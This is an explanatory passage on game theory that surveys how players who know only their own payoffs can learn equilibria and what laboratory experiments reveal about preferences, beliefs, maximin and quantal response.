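As in Harsanyi's game, Ruth's equilibrium probability depends on someone else's payoffs, here Matt's, but her rule can't use them.

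Aumann and Brandenburger observed that rational players who know their own payoffs and everyone's strategies must be in equilibrium. Players in Hart and Mas-Colell's setting can use exactly this information but may never reach equilibrium, because each player is responding to strategies that are changing at the same time.

The theorem does not rule out success in special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Knowing that a game is zero-sum gives a player information about the other's payoffs, so a rule that relies on this knowledge uses more than the player's own payoffs.

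It also allows for players who react to trends as well as to the current state, for instance by anticipating how the others' strategies will change. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), players can approach any given mixed equilibrium with a suitable rule of this type if they start nearby. But every such rule fails in some other game, and players who know only their own payoffs can't tell which rule will work in theirs.

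### Random search

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random can find a pure equilibrium in any game that has one while remembering only the last two rounds. Each player sees everyone's actions but knows only their own payoffs. If no player changed action between the last two rounds, and a player's own action was a best reply to the others, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random among all their actions.

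No player can recognize an equilibrium from their own payoffs alone, since Ruth, for example, knows only whether she is content. But if Carl keeps repeating an action, she learns that he is content too. Once the players happen to choose an equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it forever.

Remembering only one round isn't enough. In this game, the only pure equilibrium is Bottom and Right.

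| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell, at least one player is choosing a best reply. That player has to stay put, because the current cell might be the only equilibrium, depending on the other player's payoffs. So at most one player moves at a time. From the four cells in the upper left, both players would have to move to reach Bottom and Right in one step. From the other cells in the bottom row or right-hand column, the player who would have to move is the one who stays put. The players therefore never reach Bottom and Right unless they start there.

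If every equilibrium is mixed, the players need longer memories and can guarantee only an approximate equilibrium. They choose actions at random until they play the same long sequence twice in a row. Each player then checks whether their own action frequencies in that sequence are nearly a best reply to the others'. If this holds for every player, they use those frequencies as mixed strategies from then on.

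Such searches can take extremely long. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. If they choose at random, they play the equilibrium in one round out of 1,024 on average, and they must play it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. Sensible shortcuts can also prevent convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell note that players who refuse to use whichever action is currently worst never converge in Jordan's game.

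In 2006, Dean Foster and Peyton Young presented a search procedure that works even for players who see only their own payoffs and don't know they have an opponent. A player uses one mixed strategy for a long stretch, occasionally trying other actions. If another action did noticeably better, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random. In two-player games, the players spend nearly all their time close to equilibrium, though an unlucky test occasionally makes them search again. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, studied more generally what players with so little information can achieve. According to Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, he showed that such players can reach approximate equilibria, but that no single procedure leads to a pure equilibrium in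 almost every game that has one.

### Rational learning

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered far more sophisticated players. Each knows only their own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the strategies the others will follow throughout a repeated game. The players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always maximize their expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the players never give probability zero to anything their actual strategies could bring about.

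This condition holds if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others really use. Suppose Carl always copies Ruth's previous action. At first, Ruth gives this a probability of 1 percent and gives the other 99 percent to the possibility that he tosses a coin every round. Each time he copies her, the odds in favour of copying double. After ten rounds she gives it a probability of 91 percent. If she had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero however often he copied her.

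The condition is harder to meet than it sounds because Carl is also learning, so his strategy depends on his beliefs about Ruth. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that if players' beliefs allow for a wide enough range of strategies, their best replies may be strategies that their opponents don't consider.

Uncertainty about payoffs makes learning harder. In 2001 Foster and Young studied games like matching pennies in which each player's payoffs include small random amounts that the opponent doesn't know. A rational player is then almost never exactly indifferent, so she chooses one side for certain. If both players could predict such choices, one of them would want to switch. Foster and Young concluded that some rational players can't learn to predict each other from their actions alone. Rational learning doesn't require Ruth to know Carl's payoffs, but it requires her to have considered the way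 he will play, which may be no easier.

### Settling for correlated equilibrium

Players who know only their own payoffs can reach a correlated equilibrium, the kind with a mediator, by much simpler methods. Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a learning procedure that does this in 1997, and Hart and Mas-Colell published a simpler one in 2000. In the later procedure, a player looks back after each round at every round in which she chose the action she just played, and calculates how much more another action would have earned her. The larger this difference, called regret, the more likely she is to switch to that other action.

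In the earlier coordination game, matching on High gives each player 2 and matching on Low gives each player 1. Suppose Ruth has played Low in 40 of 100 rounds, and Carl played High in 25 of those 40. Low gave her a total of 15 in those rounds, and High would have given her 50. Her regret is therefore 35, or an average of 0.35 over all 100 rounds, so she has a fair chance of switching to High in the next round.

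If everyone does this, all such regrets shrink towards zero. The record of past play then meets the definition of a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator drew a past round at random and told each player what they had done in it, nobody would gain by doing something else. The players don't need an actual mediator, because their shared history correlates their actions. Multiplicative weights gives a weaker guarantee in general-sum games, because it compares a player's results only with those of playing the same action in every round.

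A correlated equilibrium may be far from any Nash equilibrium. Ruth and Carl could both play High in odd rounds and Low in even rounds. Neither would regret anything, but their choices would be linked, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently. The record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria but may keep moving within it. Hart and Mas-Colell concluded, half seriously, that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way players reach it.

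### How much the players have to tell each other

The search for Nash equilibrium is slow because of the problem itself, not just the known methods. In 2010 Hart and Yishay Mansour treated the search as a communication problem. Each player starts out knowing only their own payoff function, and the players exchange messages until they have found an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes uncoupled learning in the same way, with past play as the only message. If each player has 100 actions, one round of play conveys fewer than 7 bits per player, so a minimum number of bits implies a minimum number of rounds.

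Hart and Mansour showed that, in the worst case, the communication needed to find an exact Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. The same is true of finding a pure equilibrium. The communication needed to find a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially.

These limits didn't rule out a procedure that quickly reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is what most successful learning procedures reach. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that for some fixed margin of error, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two actions. For two players with N actions each, the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of N. (This is Aviad Rubinstein, not Ariel Rubinstein, who devised the electronic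 mail game.)

In 2018, Mika Göös and Aviad Rubinstein strengthened the two-player result by showing that the required communication grows almost as fast as N², the number of entries in one player's payoff table. So in the hardest large games, two players can hardly do better than if one tells the other her entire payoff function, with the numbers suitably rounded. This is true even if both are honest and want to help each other find the equilibrium.

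## Experiments that measure and reveal preferences

In a small game, two players could avoid such a long search by telling each other how they value the outcomes. Experimenters can arrange this by asking each player about their preferences, giving them a reason to answer honestly, and showing the answers to their opponent. They can also keep the answers private and test whether opponents can guess them.

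People may fail to play the Nash equilibrium calculated from money payoffs because they care about more than their own money, because they don't know each other's preferences, or because they don't choose best replies. Laboratory experiments have found all three causes. Showing players each other's preferences brings play closer to equilibrium, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and many players still don't choose equilibrium actions.

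### Measuring utilities and beliefs

In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) set out to measure everything that Theorem A requires two players to know. In the main experiment, 150 subjects played five two-by-two games once each, without learning the results between games. For each game they chose an action and answered a set of questions.

To measure utilities, Healy asked subjects to compare the payments in each cell, such as $5 for the subject and $10 for the other player, with a lottery. The lottery paid both players $20 with some probability and nothing otherwise. Subjects stated the probability at which they would switch from the fixed payments to the lottery. A subject who answered 40 percent has a utility of 0.4 for that cell, on a scale where $20 each is worth 1 and $0 each is worth 0. This utility reflects both the subject's attitude to risk and their feelings about the other player's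 money.

Subjects have no reason to exaggerate. If the experimenter picks this question for payment, a random draw sets the lottery's probability, and the subject gets whichever option their answer implies. Suppose someone's true switching point is 40 percent but they say 50. If the draw is 45, they receive the fixed payments even though they prefer the lottery.

Healy measured conjectures in the same way, with a bet that paid $20 if the opponent chose a particular action. Subjects also guessed their opponent's four utilities, stated how likely they thought the guess was to be right, and earned money if it was. They did the same for the opponent's conjecture. Finally, Healy taught them to calculate expected utilities and asked how likely the opponent's choice was to be "consistent", meaning that it maximized expected utility given the opponent's own answers.

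All these questions could confuse subjects, so one game served as a check. In each cell of this game, the two players received equal payments, and one equilibrium was clearly best for both. Healy's *Online Appendix to Accompany Epistemic Experiments* reports that 96.6 percent of subjects chose rationally in this game and about 95 percent stated selfish preferences. Healy therefore treats about 5 percent of answers and choices as noise.

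Brunner and colleagues used a simpler method, asking 164 subjects to rank eight pairs of payments, each with one amount for the subject and one for someone else. If the experimenters paid for this part, they drew two pairs at random and paid out the one the subject had ranked higher. About 92 percent of subjects always preferred a pair that gave both people more, but only 55 percent always preferred the pair that gave them more money. A player who knows only the table of money therefore can't safely infer how an opponent will rank its cells.

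### How well players predict each other's preferences

An earlier version of Healy's study, from 2011, compared people's guesses about their opponents with the opponents' own answers. Brunner and colleagues report that both players correctly predicted the other's ranking of the four outcomes in only 64 percent of games. If their mistakes were independent, each player was right about 80 percent of the time. Theorem A requires players to know each other's full payoff functions, not just rankings, so its condition must have held even less often.

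Players may not need to know what a particular opponent wants if they have a good idea of what people in general want. The 2024 draft illustrates this with the centipede game. Two players take turns to choose Take, which ends the game, or Pass, which continues it. In one version, with six turns, the possible payments in dollars were:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Nobody takes |
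|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 12 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 22 | 21 | 27 |
| **Second player** | 9 | 15 | 14 | 20 | 19 | 25 | 24 |

Suppose both players are selfish. At turn 6, the second player should take $25 instead of passing and getting $24. The first player should anticipate this and take $22 at turn 5 instead of ending up with $21. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player should take $12 immediately. In the final round of the experiment, however, nobody took before turn 4, and most often the game lasted until turn 6.

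Many subjects preferred to pass even if the opponent would take at the next turn, because passing cost them $1 and gave the opponent $6 more. Healy calls them altruists, though the label describes only their preferences over these payments. Their presence gave selfish players a reason to pass too. At turn 3, a selfish first player can take $17. Passing brings $16 if the opponent then takes and at least $22 if the opponent passes, so it is worthwhile if the opponent's probability of passing is above 1/6. Altruists accounted for 44 percent of the observations and passed about 90 percent of the time, so even if no one else passed, that probability would be 39 percent. More than half of the other subjects thought that a pass at the next turn was at least that likely.

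Healy then made passing more expensive.

| Cost of passing if the opponent takes next | Gain if the opponent passes | Observations in which passing was dominant | Result in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5 | 44% | Nobody took before turn 4 |
| $2 | $1 | 9% | More than two-thirds of games ended by turn 2 |
| $14 or more | $4 | 9% | 68% of games ended at turn 1 |

In the last version, nearly everyone was selfish and the standard prediction did well. The first version was closer to one of Harsanyi's games with types. It is less clear that selfish players passed because they expected altruism. Healy asked subjects only for their opponent's most likely utilities, and selfish subjects usually guessed that the opponent was selfish too. At turn 5, subjects who thought a pass was more likely also tended to think the opponent was more rational, which is consistent with expecting altruism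 rather than a mistake. But this correlation was weak enough to have arisen by chance.

### Showing players the opponent's ranking

Brunner and colleagues tested directly whether knowing the opponent's preferences matters. After ranking the payments, each subject played four games, each against a different opponent. Everyone saw their own ranking of the four cells, and 80 of the 164 subjects also saw the opponent's. One game was the table of euros that Ruth and Carl faced. Another changed only the bottom left cell:

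| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| **Down** | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

If Ruth and Carl are both selfish, Up is dominant for Ruth, and Carl's best reply to Up is Left and to Down is Right. The only equilibrium is therefore Up and Left. If Carl sees Ruth's ranking and thinks she is rational, he can work out that he should play Left. If he doesn't see her ranking, he might play Right in the hope that she prefers the outcome that gives them 7 each.

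The experiment produced 656 decisions, but only 147 of them bear on the question. In 231 cases, the player mixed both actions in at least one equilibrium, so either choice was compatible with equilibrium. In another 278 cases, the player had a dominant action and didn't need to know the opponent's ranking. In the remaining cases, the player, like Carl, had a single equilibrium action that was not dominant and faced an opponent with a dominant action. Knowledge of preferences should be especially useful to such players.

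Brunner and colleagues estimated the effect with a logit regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that a player chooses the equilibrium action. The estimate is −0.88 without the opponent's ranking, and seeing the ranking adds 0.93. Converting these figures into probabilities gives:

- without the ranking, 1 / (1 + e^0.88) = 0.29
- with the ranking, 1 / (1 + e^−0.05) = 0.51

Equilibrium play therefore rose from 29 to 51 percent, or from about 22 of 75 decisions to 37 of 72. Among subjects who never chose an action dominated under their own ranking, it rose from 24 to about 55 percent.

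The first figure is well below the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce. The modified table, which supplied 55 of the 147 decisions, suggests a reason. Most people in Carl's role cared mainly about their own money but preferred the other player to have more if their own amount stayed the same. A Carl with these preferences likes 7 each best and 3 each least. Right could bring him the best outcome and Left the worst, so he has reason to choose Right whether he is hoping for the best or avoiding the worst, but the equilibrium requires him to choose Left.

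Playing Right can make sense for Carl even after he has seen Ruth's ranking. If she plays Down with probability d, Left gives him 4 − d euros on average and Right gives him 3 + 4d, so Right is better when d is above 1/5. Across the four games, subjects with a dominant action failed to choose it about a quarter of the time. If Carl expects Ruth to play Down that often, Right gives him 4 euros on average and Left gives him 3.75. Theorem A requires players to know that their opponents are rational, which they can't learn from seeing a ranking.

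The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The journal version, Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2021), *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?*, also reports a significant increase. But according to Wolff (2025), *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"*, the rates in that version were 42 to 47 percent without the rankings and 51 to 52 percent with them. That would be an increase of at most 10 percentage points, compared with 22 in the working paper. In both versions, the rate of equilibrium play was about half when players saw the rankings. The working paper found an increase in all four games, but each game had only 28 to 55 relevant decisions, and the difference was significant only in the modified table above.

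### Avoiding the worst and aiming for the best

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether players chose the action that avoided their lowest-ranked outcome. In a two-by-two game without ties, this is the pure maximin action. They compared it with the "maxmax" action, which can lead to the player's highest-ranked outcome. The table shows how much each property multiplied the odds that a player would choose an action, with the other two properties held fixed. The figures are converted from the working paper's regression coefficients.

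| Property of the action | Opponent's ranking hidden | Opponent's ranking shown |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an equilibrium | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Avoids the player's worst outcome | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Can lead to the player's best outcome | 5.0 | 2.9 |

When subjects did not see the opponent's ranking, whether an action was part of an equilibrium had no significant effect on their choices. When they saw it, being part of an equilibrium helped to predict which actions they chose, but avoiding the worst outcome and aiming for the best still mattered at least as much. These two aims seemed to matter less once subjects saw the ranking, though the declines were not statistically significant. The journal version likewise reports that subjects were more likely to play maximin and maxmax actions than Nash actions.

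The regression probably overstates how much caution and hope matter. It includes players with a dominant action, which always avoids their worst outcome and can always lead to their best. It also excludes every subject who ever failed to choose one. Whenever the remaining subjects had a dominant action, their choice therefore automatically counted as both cautious and hopeful.

Even so, players' attraction to the best outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that people become cautious when they don't know their opponent's preferences. Some models of ambiguity allow for both optimism and pessimism, and can accommodate both kinds of choice. Brunner and colleagues show that one such model and a version of Harsanyi's approach in which some players choose at random both fit, but neither makes precise predictions for these games.

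### Wrong payoffs and missing knowledge

A researcher who assumes that everyone is selfish may wrongly conclude that people are not playing an equilibrium. Rau tested this in *Nash equilibrium play in preference games*, using some of the same data. Predictions based on subjects' stated preferences matched play significantly more often than predictions based on money. The researcher needs to know the players' preferences to make these better predictions, but the players don't need to know anything more about each other.

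Wolff (2017), in *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, measured preferences by asking 236 participants, before they played a three-player game, how much they would give for every combination of contributions by the other two. Each player had 20 euros and could put some of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each euro returned only 50 cents to its contributor. About 60 percent of participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others did, and 23 percent gave nothing whatever the others did.

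Wolff treated these answers as best replies and calculated the pure equilibria of every group the participants could have formed. In 60 percent of groups, the only equilibrium was for everyone to give nothing. Another 38 percent had several equilibria, often including one with high contributions. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion predicts several equilibria in only 6 percent of groups.

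The participants then played in new groups, choosing their contributions simultaneously. In most sessions they saw the complete answers of the other two members. Seeing these answers reduced contributions in groups where nobody should have given anything, but many people still gave something. Commenting on an earlier version of the paper, Brunner and colleagues judged the effect much smaller than the one they had found and suggested that the other players' behaviour was harder to predict in Wolff's game.

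Wolff's data on beliefs support this explanation. About 80 percent of participants chose best replies to what they expected, but their expectations were often wrong, even though they could list up to four guesses. In groups where the only equilibrium was to give nothing, about a third expected substantial contributions even from people whose answers had all been zero. Those people almost always gave nothing. Neither offering participants a list of the equilibria nor reducing the group to two made a meaningful difference. These participants had the information about preferences that Theorem A requires, but they didn't know each other's conjectures.

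In the 2025 article, Wolff compared the two problems in two-player versions of the game. The equilibria were based on preferences measured in earlier experiments with other people. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in predicting the share of players who would choose each of six contribution levels. Each error is the square root of a mean squared error from the article.

| | Equilibrium with selfish preferences | Equilibrium with measured preferences |
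|---|---|---|
| 72 players who did not see the opponent's preferences | 35 | 11 |
| 70 players who did | 26 | 4 |

Using realistic preferences improved the predictions far more than showing players each other's preferences did. Wolff concludes that the usual equilibrium fails in these games mainly because preferences are misdescribed, and less because players lack knowledge. The comparison of the two groups is imperfect, because the first played online and the second played in a laboratory as part of a longer series of tasks. The method also did less well with three players, where it was about as accurate as the best competing model.

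### Doubting what the other player wants

Carl may not know Ruth's preferences even after seeing a record of them, because she may have changed her mind. In *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, Wolff (2018) asked participants three times in one session how they would respond to another player's contributions. Between the first and second measurements, 43 percent switched from one type to another, for example from perfect to imperfect conditional cooperation, and 40 percent switched between the second and third. Wolff thinks confusion was not the main cause of the switching, because it should have faded with practice.

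Participants also saw other people's first answers and stated how likely those people were to answer the same way the second time. Wolff's 2025 article counts participants as trusting others' preferences if they put this probability at at least 80 percent for three people they would not play against. The next table shows how often an equilibrium based on both players' stated preferences predicted the exact contribution. A random guess would be right one time in six.

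| | Doubts others' preferences | Trusts others' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Own preferences unstable** | 36% | 53% |
| **Own preferences stable** | 45% | 65% |

Believing that others' preferences are stable made more difference than having stable preferences oneself. In standard theory, doubt about others' stability can change what Carl expects, but he should still choose a best reply to his expectations. In this experiment, people with such doubts were less likely to choose a best reply. Wolff suggests that their beliefs are spread over more possibilities and that people are less willing to act on such beliefs. The result is a correlation between traits, since Wolff did not assign anyone to be trusting or doubtful.

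Even participants who trusted each other's preferences sometimes faced a coordination problem, because they had several equilibria. Among the 50 participants with several equilibria, including those who did not trust others, 36 percent chose the contribution from the equilibrium that paid the pair most. Another 26 percent chose one from an equilibrium with the lowest or an intermediate total payoff, and 36 percent chose a contribution that belonged to no equilibrium.

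### Choices that payoff knowledge cannot explain

Some subjects in Healy's experiments chose actions that conflicted with their own stated preferences, whatever they knew about the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators received $10 each and two defectors $5 each, while a lone cooperator received $1 and the defector $15. About a third of subjects stated preferences that were not selfish. Of the 45 cooperators whose answers Healy could analyse, 24 chose a best reply to their conjecture about the opponent. Another 18 cooperated even though their stated utilities made defection at least as good whatever the opponent did.

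Learning the opponent's payoffs could not have given those 18 people a reason to cooperate. They were about 19 percent of the selfish subjects in the analysis, well above the 5 percent that Healy attributes to noise. Healy's preferred explanation is that they valued the act of cooperating as well as its results. The method can't capture this because it measures only the utility of payments. A person who receives $5 may feel differently depending on whether their own choice or the other player's kept them from getting $100, but the method gives both cases the same utility.

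Another of Healy's games separates maximin from uncertainty about the opponent.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | $10, $5 | $15, $15 |
| **Down** | $5, $10 | $1, $1 |

Up is dominant for a selfish Row, and all 75 people in that role chose it. All 67 selfish people in Column's role thought Up likely enough to make Right their best reply, yet 14 of them chose Left, the pure maximin action. Some of these 14 had given Up a probability of 100 percent, and were protecting themselves from a $1 outcome that they had correctly predicted would not happen. In a separate group of 30 Column players who saw Row's move before choosing, 28 played Right.

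Healy suggests that players are averse to losses only while the opponent's move is unknown. Ambiguity aversion of the kind described earlier doesn't explain their choices, because someone who considers a range of probabilities would have bet according to the lowest probability of Up. If Right is the better choice at that probability, it is also better at every higher one.

A third game had two equilibria: Up and Left, which paid $15 to Row and $5 to Column, and Down and Right, which paid $5 to Row and $10 to Column. The other cells paid $1 or $2. Many players insisted on the equilibrium they preferred, even when they expected the opponent to do the same. Given their own beliefs, 53 selfish Column players should have chosen Left. The median probability they assigned to Up was 90 percent, yet 27 of them chose Right. Of 23 Row players who likewise should have chosen Down, 20 chose Up. Healy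 calls this stubbornness. It nearly disappeared when Column could see Row's move first. After Up, 26 of 28 Column players chose Left.

Healy found no significant correlation in irrational behavior between any two of the five games, which makes it hard to explain the irrational choices by a single flaw in reasoning or a fixed group of careless subjects.

### When questions and incentives change the results

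Asking people about their preferences and beliefs may change how they play. To check this, Healy repeated the five games with 60 new subjects who weren't asked these questions. In the game with two equilibria, the share of Row players who insisted on Up fell from 93 to 63 percent. The questions may have caused some of the stubbornness, but without them Healy couldn't tell whether people's beliefs had changed too.

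Right was also more popular without the questions in the game where some Column players had chosen maximin. Left was chosen by 19 of 75 Column players with the questions and 2 of 30 without them. This difference is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons that Healy made, but it weakens the evidence that people use maximin when they can predict their opponent. The questions made no significant difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in the two versions of the centipede game that Healy repeated.

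Playing a game can also change the preferences players report. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first, second movers stated more selfish utilities if the first mover had defected. Many had probably waited to see that move before stating their utilities. Their choices looked highly rational partly because their stated preferences had adjusted to the situation.

People may gain by lying if their opponents will see their answers, as a selfish Carl could when describing his tastes to Ruth. In other games, a generous player might pretend to be selfish so that the opponent will give way. Brunner and colleagues told subjects in advance that others might see their rankings, but not which games would follow. Wolff used several unrelated tasks with new partners, explained each task only when it began, and paid for just one. This made it hard for participants to tell which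 answers were worth distorting.

Brunner and colleagues also looked for signs of lying in subjects' later choices. If Carl falsely claimed to prefer 7 each to taking 8, he might then choose an action that was dominated according to his stated ranking. Subjects chose such actions in 26 percent of the relevant games when opponents saw their rankings and in 24 percent when they did not, not a significant difference. This test would miss lies that didn't affect which actions were dominated. About a third of subjects contradicted their own ranking at least once, so the choices were also quite noisy.

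Low stakes may have contributed to that noise. To discourage lying, Brunner and colleagues paid for the rankings with probability 7/8 and for one of the four games with probability 1/8. A choice that earned 4 euros more in one game therefore raised a subject's expected pay by only 12.5 cents. Paying for the games more often would have given subjects more reason to think carefully about them, but also to misstate their preferences beforehand.

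## Experiments that hide payoffs or separate maximin from Nash equilibrium

A player whose choices take no account of the opponent's payoffs may not know them, or may know them but not use them, like the participants in Wolff's experiment who saw that a partner gave nothing in any situation and still expected that partner to contribute. Telling her the payoffs would help only if she doesn't know them. Both cases can produce the same choices, so experimenters have also hidden payoffs and recorded which ones people choose to look at.

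### Playing without the opponent's payoffs

In an early comparison published in 1963, Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had pairs of students play rival firms and repeatedly choose how much to produce. Some students knew only their own profits for each combination of quantities, while others also knew their rival's. Pairs who knew only their own profits mostly ended up close to the Nash equilibrium. Results varied more among fully informed pairs, because some held back output to raise both firms' profits and others competed so hard that both earned little.

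The two firms described earlier, whose profit per unit is 12 euros minus 1 euro for every unit they produce in total, show how this can happen. A firm's best reply to a rival's quantity y is (12 − y)/2. If both firms start at 2 units and each replies to what the other produced last time, they move to 5, then 3.5, then 4.25, and approach the equilibrium quantity of 4. Neither needs to know the other's profits to do this. Firms that know each other's profits can see that both would gain if each produced 3 units. They can also try to earn more than each other, in which case each produces 6 units and earns nothing.

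In 1994 Dilip Mookherjee and Barry Sopher reported a similar comparison for matching pennies. In one treatment the players saw only their own past choices and winnings, and in the other they knew the payoffs and saw the opponent's choices. Players divided their choices fairly evenly between the two sides, as they would in equilibrium. This is weak evidence of learning, because someone who chose at random without understanding the game would do the same.

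A player can reach equilibrium without working out the opponent's payoffs. *Can You Guess the Game You're Playing?* (Oechssler and Schipper, 2000) studies separately whether players learn the payoffs and whether they reach equilibrium. Subjects played two-by-two games repeatedly without knowing the opponent's payoffs, and earned money for guessing them correctly. In a later experiment on the same questions, Anke Gerber's subjects identified the opponent's payoffs much more often in games with a pure equilibrium than in games with only a mixed one. This makes sense, since an opponent who settles on one action reveals more about his preferences than one who keeps switching. Her subjects became good at predicting their opponents, but they rarely played an equilibrium of the repeated game, and those who had identified the payoffs were no more likely to do so.

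*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) hid the payoff rules from subjects in one treatment. Its 236 subjects played in groups of four, with new groups every round. In each round a subject received 40 coins and could put any number of them into a common pot. In one version of the game, each coin in the pot paid every member 0.4 coins, so giving nothing was dominant. In the other it paid every member 1.6 coins, so giving everything was dominant. Subjects in the black-box treatment did not know that they were playing with other people. The instructions described a box that converted coins put in to coins paid out, partly at random, and for 20 rounds the subjects saw only their own results. In other treatments they learned the rules and saw what their group had contributed.

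When giving nothing was dominant, contributions fell towards zero at a similar pace with and without information. Only some subjects learned to give everything when that was dominant, and learning was especially slow in the black box. A 2013 version of the study reported about the same rate of convergence with and without information, but this seems to hold mainly for the game in which giving nothing was dominant.

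The second game is harder to learn, probably because the effect of a subject's own choice is much harder to notice. Moving from 0 to 40 coins changes a subject's payoff by 24 coins in either game, but the other three members can change it by up to 48 coins in the first game and up to 192 in the second. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* describes further evidence for this explanation. In 237 published contribution games, contributions declined more slowly when groups were large or each coin in the pot paid more, and black-box experiments showed that both conditions hinder learning from payoffs.

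Black-box subjects searched much as the random procedures described earlier require. They repeated their last contribution 23 percent of the time after their payoff fell and 33 percent of the time after it held steady or rose. When they changed their contribution, they moved it by an average of 11.4 coins after a fall and 9.2 coins otherwise. Subjects who knew the rules and saw what others gave had similar habits. Nax and colleagues concluded that some people continue to act as if they were in a black box when they are not.

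The experiment is a limited test of learning without the opponent's payoffs, because each version of the game has a dominant action, which players can find from their own payoffs. People also sometimes misunderstand their own payoffs, even after an explanation. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that 616 people played a contribution game with computers, where giving money away benefited nobody. 504 of them gave something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the money available.

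### Games in which maximin and equilibrium differ

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested whether people prefer maximin in unprofitable games, where Nash equilibrium gives players no more than maximin guarantees them. They used two such games, which differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was.

Many people did not play the equilibrium strategy, as its critics had predicted, but the critics were wrong that these people would play maximin instead. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53 percent of the choices in either game, and players did not settle on one as they gained experience during the experiment. Which strategy they chose more often depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither theory gives this risk any role, and someone committed to maximin would use it however risky the alternative was.

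When a theory predicts a mixture, it is hard to infer a player's intended probabilities from a single choice, so Noussair and Willinger let subjects choose the probabilities themselves in an unprofitable game with two actions for each player. According to *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, both the chosen probabilities and the resulting actions were far from Nash equilibrium and from maximin. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the average choices well.

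In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. They also correctly anticipate how often the others make mistakes. In the usual version, players choose an action with expected payoff u with probability proportional to e^(λu). If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing a best reply. The next table applies this to Harsanyi's game with λ = 1, both with the original payoffs and with Row's payoff in the top left cell raised from 3 to 5.

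| | Row plays Top, original | Row plays Top, after the rise | Column plays Left, original | Column plays Left, after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | 25% | 17% | 40% | 40% |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 80% | 80% | 50% | 33% |
| **Quantal response** | 66% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

Quantal response equilibrium predicts 67 percent for Left, which is higher than the figure from maximin or Nash equilibrium, so it is not simply a compromise between them. Like Nash equilibrium, it uses both players' payoffs. The three theories also disagree about how Row reacts when Top becomes more attractive to her. She plays Top less often under maximin, just as often in a Nash equilibrium and more often in a quantal response equilibrium.

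### Raising a player's own payoff

Experiments clearly support the third answer. In 1995 Jack Ochs reported on repeated games in which Row's payoff for one combination of actions was 1, 4 or 9 times her payoff for another. In equilibrium, she would play each action half the time in all three games. When the payoff was 9 times as high, players in the Row role chose the more attractive action about 60 percent of the time.

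The effect can be much larger when people play only once. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt used a version of matching pennies with payments in cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

They then changed only Row's payment for the outcome Top and Left, from 80 to 320 in one variant and to 44 in another. The table compares the theories' predictions with the choices of 25 people in each role.

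| Row's payment for Top and Left | Top: equilibrium | Top: maximin | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 12.5% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 91% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Equilibrium predicts Row's choices poorly, and maximin predicts them even worse. Column's choices are closer to equilibrium, and they show that many people use their opponent's payoffs. Column's payments are identical in all three games, so only Row's payments can explain why 48 percent chose Left in one game, 16 percent in another and 80 percent in the third. In the game where Row could win 320 cents, most Column players seem to have guessed that Row would try for it and chosen Right, which would then pay them 80 cents.

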